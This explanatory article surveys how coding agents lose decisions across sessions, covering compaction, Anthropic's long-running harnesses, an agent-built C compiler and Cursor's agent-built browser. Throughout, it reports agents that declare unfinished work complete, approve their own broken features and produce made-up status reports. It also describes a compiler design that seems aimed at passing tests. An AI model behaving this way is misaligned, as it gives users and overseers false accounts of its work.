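# Cross-session incoherence in coding agents and the limits of autonomous long-horizon engineering

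## What coding agents keep and lose between sessions

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, test and change software with little human help. Well-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Agents work in sessions, which are separate runs that each start with an empty context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). The agent's only information about earlier sessions comes from what the user supplies and the files it reads. Large programs take many sessions, and the code written in each one has to fit decisions made in earlier ones. Cross-session incoherence occurs when it doesn't fit, so that parts of the program that each work alone contradict one another once they are joined. Forecasts of how soon AI systems could do AI research by themselves depend partly on this problem, because such research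 would need agents that can keep a project coherent for weeks.

### The loop and the window

An agent's model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, starts sessions, stores files and runs checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's harness runs. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder or run the tests. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a final message. By then it may have repeated hundreds of times, and the main product is usually the changed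 files on disk.

A coding agent's model keeps nothing from one query to the next. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a teaching agent whose harness provides continuity by sending the model a fresh account of the task and the steps so far before every query.

That account grows with each file the agent reads and each test it runs, up to the limit of the context window. The window holds both the model's input and its output, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models. That is enough for several novels, but a program of half a million lines, at roughly ten tokens per line, would need five times as much.

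### What compaction keeps

When the window is nearly full, most harnesses compact it by having a model summarise the conversation, then replacing the conversation with the summary so that the same agent can carry on. Claude Code also reloads the project's main instruction file and re-reads up to five of the most recently changed files, though it restores only the path of any that exceed 5,000 tokens. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, reports that Gemini CLI, Google's agent, also has the model check its summary for missing information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file.

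Files on disk remain intact, so an agent that has forgotten how far it got can check its own code. This helps explain a result from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents on long tasks and forced compaction at different points. Scores were nearly the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or 380,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows and enough compactions to compare.

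Rules fared worse. One of the tasks was to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. The prompt set three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the conversation. On average, the summary had lost about one of the three after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

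Decisions can be lost in the same way. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a session in which an agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, had worked out how to make text copied from a terminal program come out clean. It had recorded the decision only in its reasoning and had not yet written the code when the harness compacted the session. Afterwards the agent told the user that the approach was impossible and delivered a workaround.

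The researchers froze the session just before that compaction and resumed it many times. The agent kept to its plan in 15 of 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with the harness's default summary. In most of the runs that lost the plan, the agent returned to a doubt it had already settled, because it could easily derive the doubt again from the code but not the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, resumed the same frozen session and kept the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary, because every summary presented the half-finished work as a closed investigation that had found no way in. With the researchers' own compactor, which preserves the agent's visible messages word for word, it kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs. The researchers chose this single case because something had gone wrong in it, so the results show how a decision gets lost but are little evidence of how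 often that happens.

### What a context reset keeps

A compacted session is still one session. In a context reset, the harness ends the session, clears the context window completely and starts a new agent from a written handover, usually a few files. According to Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but it works only if the handover contains enough for the next agent to continue. Anthropic's engineers needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and they removed the resets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

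Even without deliberate resets, though, sessions remain separate. A user can reopen an old Claude Code session with its history, but a new session, or another agent given the next task, starts with an empty context window. Context windows have grown a thousand-fold, as Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) point out in *Stratum*, but agents still begin each session with no memory of past work.

The new agent still has the code, the tests and the commit history, a dated record of every saved change with a short message for each. It may also have project memory, meaning files or a database where agents record decisions, progress and conventions for later sessions. In Claude Code, this consists of an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, which the user writes, and a notes file, which the agent writes for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes file load at the start of each session.

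Coding agents mostly lose the reasons behind the code between sessions. Leth (2026), in *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, gives an example from developing a food-journal app. Leth banned a word from the interface because it promised more certainty than the app could deliver, and removed it everywhere, but did not write the decision down. A few weeks later, a session with no record of the ban used the word again in new text that was otherwise reasonable. Postponed work is lost in a similar way. Leth observes that after a couple of weeks, nobody can tell a deferred item from a forgotten one. The finished code doesn't show failed attempts either, and *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, lists retrying a fix that has already failed among the most wasteful habits of a new session.

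Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested whether a better model can work out a decision that nobody wrote down. A small codebase contained two interchangeable login modules, and the team had approved only one, but nothing in the code showed which. Without a record of the decision, Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 both used the unapproved module in every trial. With the record, neither did. The experiment had five trials per model, and Muku designed it so that the models could not infer the decision from the code. Real codebases usually leave hints, such as which module the rest of the program already uses, and a stronger model should find more of them. Better models therefore cannot solve the whole problem, but the part they cannot solve is smaller than this experiment might suggest.

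### Three kinds of incoherence

Cross-session incoherence is a conflict between work from different sessions, caused by a later session lacking or not using something an earlier one had established. These conflicts mostly involve shared numbering, interfaces and invariants.

Suppose agents build a mail program over five sessions. In session 1, the agent writes the server, which stores the mail and carries out numbered commands from the app on the user's computer. The design notes list codes 1 to 6. The agent needs a command for deleting a message, gives it code 7, and forgets to update the notes. In session 2, a fresh agent writes the app. It needs a command for archiving, sees that the list ends at 6, and uses 7. It tests the app against a small stand-in for the server, which it also wrote. The stand-in treats 7 as "archive", so the tests pass. The server's tests also pass, because they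 expect 7 to delete. Once someone connects the app to the real server, pressing Archive deletes the message.

That is a clash of shared numbering, meaning the identifiers that separate parts of a system must agree on, such as message codes, version numbers or requirement numbers. Summaries are a poor place to keep these identifiers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that condensing old records can delete the exact identifier a later action needs, even when the resulting summary scores well on general recall.

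An interface is the agreed way for one part of a program to call another or pass it data. Suppose the notes describe a server function, `expire(message, days)`. In session 3 the agent reverses the two arguments to match the rest of the code and updates every existing call, but not the notes. In session 4 another agent, working from the notes, writes `expire(4512, 30)` to remove message 4512 after 30 days. The program will instead remove message 30 after 4,512 days. Both arguments are whole numbers, so the code compiles without a warning.

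Agents have trouble with interfaces even within a single session. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several code repositories, sorts failed runs by their main cause. Mismatches between repositories, mostly in interfaces and data formats, were the most common cause, accounting for 44.2% of the GPT model's failures and 41.2% of the Claude model's. The benchmark counts logic errors and regressions (breaking something that worked before) separately.

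An invariant is a condition that every part of a system must keep true. In the mail program, every write to the database must also go into a log, so operators can rebuild a mailbox after a crash. Session 5 adds a bulk import that writes straight to the database for speed. Its tests check that the messages arrive, and the tests pass. Months later a disk fails, and the rebuilt mailbox lacks every imported message.

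Automatic checks catch some of these problems far more easily than others. The first clash is unlikely if the app and the server both read their codes from one shared file. A type checker, which verifies that each call passes the right type of data, finds many changed interfaces but would miss this one. The logging rule is harder to check because nothing in the import code refers to it, and only a test written for that rule would fail.

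Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, put the common mechanism into a formula. For an edit $e$, let $C$ be the set of facts elsewhere in the project that the edit must agree with, $R$ the facts in the agent's context at that moment, and $K$ the facts that the model knows from training. The "coherence debt" of the edit is the number of needed facts that neither source covers:

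$$D(e) = |C \setminus (R \cup K)|$$

In the mail program, the fact that 7 means "delete" belongs to $C$. It is not in $R$, because the agent in session 2 never opened the server's code, and it cannot be in $K$, because no training data contains the codes of a private project. The debt is only one fact, but that is enough to cause a bug. An agent with a debt of zero has every fact it needs but can still write bad code.

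Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments also help explain why such failures are so easy to miss. When they withheld a fact, agents that had the tools to act generally went ahead, guessing the missing value or making up the missing file. Some models reported that they were stuck in every trial, and others never did.

### Failures that look similar

An agent can also fail to recall a fact within one long session, even when the fact is still in its context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's recall as the window holds more tokens. In the mail program, the agent would have read the server's code that morning and still have taken 7. Newer tests find less of this decline than the term suggests. Muku buried one fact among four near-copies, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right one in contexts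 of up to about 280,000 tokens. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a fact at the far end of a 128,000-character context was as useful as one right beside the edit. Both tests stop well short of a million tokens, and finding a fact is easier than keeping a plan straight for hours. Still, missing facts look like a bigger danger for recent models than distant ones.

Coding agents can make mistakes without forgetting anything. In one task, Valente asked Ark, running on GPT-5.4 mini, to rename a function throughout a small shop application. The run was short, and the agent had access to everything it needed in that single session. It changed the definition and the visible test but missed other places that used the old name, so the visible tests passed and the hidden ones crashed.

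Agents that work at the same time can also make incompatible changes. In another of Muku's experiments, one agent renamed a field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, while a second agent wrote code against the old name. Their changes merged without conflict, but the result was wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, this happened in all 15 runs without coordination, and a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file did not help. All 15 runs succeeded when the second agent received the new definition in advance and its work was merged after the first agent's. The missing fact resembles the one in the mail program, but no earlier session had settled it. Better notes about the past would therefore not have supplied it, and the remedy is to schedule the work.

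Human teams have most of these problems too. People forget, change jobs and go on holiday, and Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that each person added to a project increases the work of coordinating it. Software teams respond with shared lists of codes, type checkers, code review, tests that run on every merge, and written records of decisions that include the rejected options. They also have colleagues who remember that a decision was made, even if they forget what it was, and know whom to ask. When agents build a project alone, each session in effect starts with an entirely new staff, so the written record has to preserve much more, and agents may trust it too much. Mohammadi and colleagues found that when a written standard conflicted with working code, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when doing so led to worse code. An outdated convention file did more harm than having none.

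## Anthropic's web application builds

Anthropic has published two accounts of agents building whole web applications from a request of about one sentence. In the first, from November 2025, the agent in each session left files for the next agent to read. By the second, from March 2026, newer models could finish a build in one long session, and the engineers had become more concerned with agents that approved their own broken work.

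### A written handover for every session

Justin Young's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) first describes how Anthropic's engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows, with a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The agent did not produce a production-quality app, even though its harness, the Claude Agent SDK, could compact the conversation as the context window filled.

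The agent often tried to build the whole app at once, ran out of context halfway through a feature, and left that feature unfinished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that several features already worked and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as finished without testing them properly. They ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, or sent the server a request from the command line, but didn't notice that the feature failed for someone using the app in a browser.

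Half-built features and premature endings get worse when an agent doesn't know what it did or planned in earlier sessions. Untested features are a different problem, because an agent can write a broken feature and approve it within the same session.

Young's solution was to give the first session a separate job. Anthropic calls this session the initializer agent, although it has the same tools and harness as later sessions and differs only in its opening prompt. It sets up a git repository and a progress file where every session logs what it did. It also writes `init.sh`, a script that starts the app's server, so later sessions don't have to work out how. Finally, it expands the user's request into a list of features. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing.

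The list is in JSON, a text format with named fields. In the mail program, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Archiving a message moves it out of the inbox",
  "steps": [
    "Open the inbox and select a message",
    "Press Archive",
    "Check that the message has left the inbox",
    "Check that it appears in the archive folder"
  ],
  "passes": false
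}
```

Later sessions may change only the `passes` field, and their prompt includes strongly worded instructions not to delete or edit the tests. Young settled on JSON because Claude was less likely to improperly alter or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic staff, point out in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't make such edits impossible.

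In each later session, the agent works on one feature. It checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the commit history, and picks the most important feature that doesn't yet pass. Before writing any code, it starts the server and tests the app's basic functions, which for the claude.ai clone meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If an earlier session left the app broken, the agent repairs it first. It then builds the feature and tests it through Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program click and type in a real browser. Finally, it commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file. If a change goes wrong, the agent can use git to return to the last working version.

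Anthropic calls the one-feature rule critical and reports that browser testing dramatically improved performance. It gives no success rates or number of runs, and it published no comparison with one of the files left out, so the improvement could come mainly from better records or mainly from better tests. Puppeteer couldn't show Claude the browser's built-in alert boxes. Features that relied on them tended to have more bugs, even though the sessions had the same kind of notes, which suggests that the tests mattered a great deal.

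In the mail program, this harness would probably expose the clash over code 7, because the session that adds archiving has to press Archive in an app connected to the real server and would find the message gone. It would likely miss the swapped arguments, because no browser test waits 30 days for a message to expire, and the import that skips the log, because nothing about it looks wrong to a user. The feature list covers what a user should be able to do but has no field for message codes, argument orders or rules that apply across features. A later agent learns of these only if it finds them in the code or an earlier agent happened to mention them in the progress file or a commit message.

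The list can also preserve mistakes. Wilson says the initializer could write out hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out design decisions that were wrong from the start. That fits Mohammadi and colleagues' finding that agents follow a written standard even when it makes the code worse.

### A builder and a critic

Prithvi Rajasekaran's *Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a second harness. Agents working on complex tasks still went off course over time. They also tended to praise their own work confidently when asked to assess it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate agent also tended to judge the work generously, but making it sceptical was much easier than making a builder critical of its own work.

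The new harness has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would spread into everything built on it. The generator then writes the app one feature at a time, in stages that Anthropic calls sprints. The evaluator tests each sprint's work by clicking through the running app as a user would, using Playwright, another tool for controlling a browser. It also checks the server's responses and the database's contents. It grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed report of what went wrong.

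Because the specification is deliberately vague, the generator and evaluator have to agree before each sprint on what counts as finished. The generator writes a file that proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies with objections, for example that the tests are weak or miss unusual cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. Anthropic calls the result a sprint contract. In one build, the contract for a single sprint had 27 criteria.

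The agents write a contract just before the work, when they can already see the code it has to fit, so its technical details are less likely to be out of date than they would be in the earlier feature list. But a contract covers only one sprint. A rule such as "every write goes into the log" would protect the mail program's later features only if the later contracts repeated it or an automatic test enforced it.

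Prabaker's team tried giving the evaluator the generator's full record of its work, but preferred a structured handover because an evaluator that saw the generator's reasoning could adopt its mistaken confidence. The team wanted the evaluator to report what was wrong with the app and leave the generator to find the cause.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making simple retro video games. The program was supposed to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up a game), behaviours for the characters and objects, and a mode for playing the result. Both runs used Claude Opus 4.5. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment, gives the duration and cost of each run.

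| | Single agent | Three-agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | The one-sentence request | 16 features over ten sprints |
| Play mode | Characters appear but ignore the keyboard | The player's character moves and collides with walls |

The single agent's program looked right at first. It had a sprite editor with a canvas and a preview, and its play mode displayed the characters, a score and a health bar. But the arrow keys and space bar did nothing. Rajasekaran read the code and found that the connection between the entity definitions and the game runtime was broken, though nothing on the screen showed where.

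An entity is a character or object in the game. The editor stores a definition of each entity, and the runtime is supposed to read those definitions and make the entities act. The agent had built both parts, but they did not work together, so this was an interface failure like the one in the mail program. One agent wrote both parts in a 20-minute run and could have opened either at any time, so the failure did not come from a loss between sessions. The agent evidently never made a proper attempt to play the game.

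The evaluator did try to play the game. The finished version responded to the keys, but it still had faults, including a character that sank into a platform after jumping onto it and a wall too high to get past. Along the way, the evaluator found other faults that only showed up in use. One was in the order of the server's routes, the patterns that decide which code handles a request. If a general pattern comes first, it can capture requests meant for a more specific one. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the faulty order passed the unit tests but could have broken the app in production.

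This is a weak comparison of harnesses. Anthropic reports only one run of each on this request. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, and Anthropic did not give the single agent a similar budget or tell it to play its own game before stopping. The harness added a planner, an evaluator and extra hours all at once, so we cannot tell which of them was responsible for the result. The run is also little evidence about work across separate sessions, because the harness used compaction within one continuous session, without context resets.

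Rajasekaran also judged the results, after tuning the evaluator to agree with those same judgements. In early runs the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt. This overlap between tuning and judging matters for claims about polish and design, but much less for the main finding, since anyone can press an arrow key and see whether the character moves.

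### Parts that newer models did not need

Anthropic's engineers first removed the context reset, which compensated for Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early, a habit they call "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 can track how much of its context window remains, and an Anthropic guide from 2025 warned users about the problem. With Opus 4.5 the resets "had become dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

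Anthropic's staff do not quite agree on when the behaviour disappeared. Three of the company's posts say it ended with Opus 4.5. In the talk, Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 had the behaviour and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The posts may all repeat one team's observation, so their number doesn't settle the question. Either way, the behaviour disappeared within one or two model releases.

Rajasekaran next removed the sprints, which the generator no longer needed with Opus 4.6. He had first cut the harness back radically, but could not match the original's performance or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. He kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built an app with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but it now tested the app at the end of the build instead of after every sprint.

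| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Wrapping up too early | Needed | Removed | Not used |
| One feature at a time | Attempting too much at once | Used | Used | Removed |
| Planner | Building too little | Not yet introduced | Used | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | Approving unfinished work | Not yet introduced | After each sprint | At the end of the build |

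Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The result had a working mixer and timeline, and a built-in assistant could compose a short piece by operating the program's controls. The music was poor, and because Claude could not hear it, the evaluator was of little use in judging it.

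The evaluator caught features that were only superficially implemented. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the synthesiser had no controls. After a round of repairs, the record button still switched on and off without capturing sound. Young had described much the same fault in November, when agents marked broken features as finished. Opus 4.6 could keep a long build on course without sprints, but it still presented unfinished features as complete.

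Anthropic published no figures from the step-by-step removals, and the music program is a different task from the game maker, so the lower cost doesn't show that the simpler harness is more efficient. BrowseComp offers a cleaner comparison, although it tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, which is very different from keeping a program consistent. Anthropic reports that with the same compaction setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was. Newer models are also better at searching, so not all of the rise comes from better summaries. The flat result for Sonnet 4.5 is more informative, because it suggests that the model could not use the extra budget.

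The notes that models write for themselves have also improved. Anthropic had models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files organized into folders, including one file of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges. Similar notes could keep a coding agent from retrying failed fixes, but a game is only indirect evidence that agents write such notes in software projects.

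### Guidance for later models

Some of the problems Anthropic first described in earlier models persisted in later ones. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (June 2026), which covers Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, warns that Claude may declare a long, complex task done after finishing only part of it, such as 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Claude also tends to prefer its own findings when asked to check them, and it can drift from the original goal, especially when compaction drops a requirement or a prohibition.

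The remedy is again to divide the work among agents with separate context windows, but Claude now designs the arrangement itself by writing a short program that starts the agents, gives each a narrow task and combines their results. For rules that Claude keeps missing even when they are in the project's instruction file, Anthropic suggests one checking agent per rule. Of all the measures in these posts, this comes closest to protecting an invariant. If someone had written the rule down, an agent that looked only for database writes that skip the log would have a good chance of finding the faulty import in the mail program.

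Anthropic removed much more for the next generation of models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations. The deleted text was largely general advice on how to work, such as when to write comments. A model can learn such advice in training, unlike a private project's message codes.

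Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that the model completes runs lasting several days and retains its instructions well. The guide also reports a mild recurrence of context anxiety. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain, so Anthropic advises hiding the count. The guide adds that using agents with a fresh context to check the work tends to be more effective than having the model criticize its own. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to check every progress claim against an actual tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports. The same instruction would help keep progress files accurate, which matters because a later session has little reason to doubt what it reads there.

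By November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covered Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and it still recommended a special prompt for the first context window, a structured list of tests, a start-up script, progress notes and git. It also suggested considering a fresh window instead of compaction, because recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. Much of the wording comes straight from the 2025 guide, with "Sonnet 4.5" changed to "Claude's latest models", so it supports Young's harness less strongly than it appears to. The advice may still be right, but its inclusion is weak evidence that anyone has retested it on the new models.

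Anthropic has also changed what happens to the material that compaction removes. Summarising requires guessing what later work will need, and a wrong guess cannot be undone if the harness discards the original. The harness in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running work, keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window, and the agent can reread any part of it. Anthropic presents this as a way to make the loss reversible. However, the agent will look only if it realises that something is missing, and in the mail program the agent that chose code 7 had no reason to suspect a problem.

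All of the applications in Anthropic's two accounts started from an empty folder, and the longest build with a published duration took six hours. Wilson said the full harness mainly suits new projects unless a team customises and tests it for an existing one, and Prabaker named no internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. For projects that continue after the first build, Prabaker's team keeps a current description of the code and a dated log of what the agents tried and whether it worked. Prabaker said this has been enough for people and Claude Code to continue the work together, but that doesn't show how well the agents would manage alone. Anthropic's C compiler, which a team of agents built, was a much larger test of how well agents can continue a project by themselves.

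## A C compiler and a web browser built by teams of agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents at Anthropic spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A month earlier, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* had reported that hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote a web browser in about a week. The browser's published code failed to build when an outside developer first tried it.

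### Nearly 2,000 sessions on one compiler

Carlini's agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. The average session cost about $10 and so added only a small piece to a program written mostly in other sessions.

The finished compiler built a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor (x86, ARM and RISC-V). It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, including Opus 4.5, which wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

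Some parts never worked properly. An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC, an open-source C compiler, for that step. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. Some projects didn't compile. The compiled code was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

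### Claiming tasks through files

The harness used a simple script to run each agent in an endless loop. Every pass started a new session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. The prompt contained instructions to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going. No agent directed the others, and the harness gave them no way to exchange messages.

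An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, for example `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first file and forced the second agent to choose another task. When an agent finished, it pulled in the others' changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but according to Carlini, Claude could resolve them.

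Claim files cover only work in progress. A new session could learn about earlier work from the code, the tests, the commit history and the progress files that Carlini told agents to keep up to date. Agents stuck on a bug also often kept a list of failed approaches. Agents still frequently wrote functions that already existed, and Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and merging the duplicates.

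Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window, and wrote the details to a log that agents could search. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but the samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests. Carlini also watched for the mistakes agents were making and designed new tests to catch them, so although the agents wrote the code by themselves, a person kept improving the feedback they worked from.

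### GCC as a test oracle

This arrangement worked well when there were many independent failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle, an independent source of correct answers. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let the agents each work on different bugs in different files.

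Even then, some pairs of files failed when used together although each file worked on its own, like the app and server in the mail program. Finding these pairs took a further search.

### Regressions near the end

Late in the project, agents began to break existing functions nearly every time they added a feature. Carlini set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change, and enforced the rules more strictly so that new commits could not break old code.

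It is unclear how well this worked. Carlini doesn't report the number of regressions before and after, and writes that new features and fixes frequently broke existing functionality during attempts to remove the compiler's last limitations. Even when continuous integration keeps out a bad change, the agent still has to find a good one. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

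The overall design held up better. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, read the code and its history. The basic architecture was there from the first major commit, and Lattner (2026) found in *The Claude C Compiler* that it stayed coherent across subsystems. It closely followed textbook practice and the designs of LLVM and GCC.

That familiarity probably made continuity easier. In Mohammadi and colleagues' formula, many of the facts each session needed were part of $K$, the information the model retains from training. Notes don't have to explain how a compiler's stages usually fit together, and public standards define the C language and the processors' instruction codes. Private projects have their own conventions, so the compiler is weaker evidence about them than its size suggests.

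Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and expected the compiler to do poorly on code beyond its test suite. Reports in the compiler's bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

### Why equal agents failed at Cursor

*Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Lin began the browser with a single agent, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, declared success far too early and got stuck on complex details. Lin later switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which followed long instructions more precisely.

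The agents in the first team had equal roles and recorded what they were working on in one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did the work of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

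Carlini's 16 agents also had equal status and used locks. But each task had its own lock file, so an agent claiming one task did not hold up agents that wanted another, and the failing tests made the next step obvious. The models and projects also differed, so Cursor's experience doesn't show that equal agents can never work.

### Planners and workers

Cursor next divided the work among a planner, an executor responsible for carrying out the plan by giving tasks to workers, and a judge that decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and agents taking a bad approach could not change it until the next round. Cursor then gave the planning to the executor and dropped the judge. The overloaded executor paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported that it was finished when it was not.

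In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task a handoff describing what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan.

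Planners keep track of the overall project and workers keep track of the details, so neither has to fit both into one context window. The planner still has to stay on course for days. Long runs tended to drift, so Cursor had agents regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had mostly kept going without drifting from the task. Lin was more cautious and said that the system still needed periodic fresh starts.

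At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents across several large machines and made roughly 1,000 commits an hour. Lin said the result was over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, while a later outside analysis counted more than three million lines.

Cursor deliberately let agents commit code with small errors. Earlier, when it required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady once agents could leave repairs to others, but recommends a final clean-up before release.

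### Did the browser work?

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The developer also tested the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The repository had no build instructions, and its automatic checks were failing.

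This is strong evidence that Cursor published broken code, but weaker evidence that the browser had never worked. At the peak rate, 100 commits cover about six minutes, and Cursor had accepted that individual commits might not compile.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on Hacker News that the build errors were now fixed and that the failing check was not a standard one. Another user asked whether an agent or a person had made the repairs. A reader found signs that Cursor's agent had helped with at least one of them, but the signs don't show whether it acted alone.

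Simon Willison followed the new build instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he reports in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. A few days later, he saw the browser load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, did not work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still writing the engine that runs it.

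Instead of waiting for that engine, another agent added an existing one, QuickJS, for someone to replace later. Agents also used a ready-made library for parts of page layout, although Cursor had described the browser as built from scratch. Lin accepted that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves. He attributed the problem to his not having specified which libraries they could use, and a later run with explicit rules corrected it.

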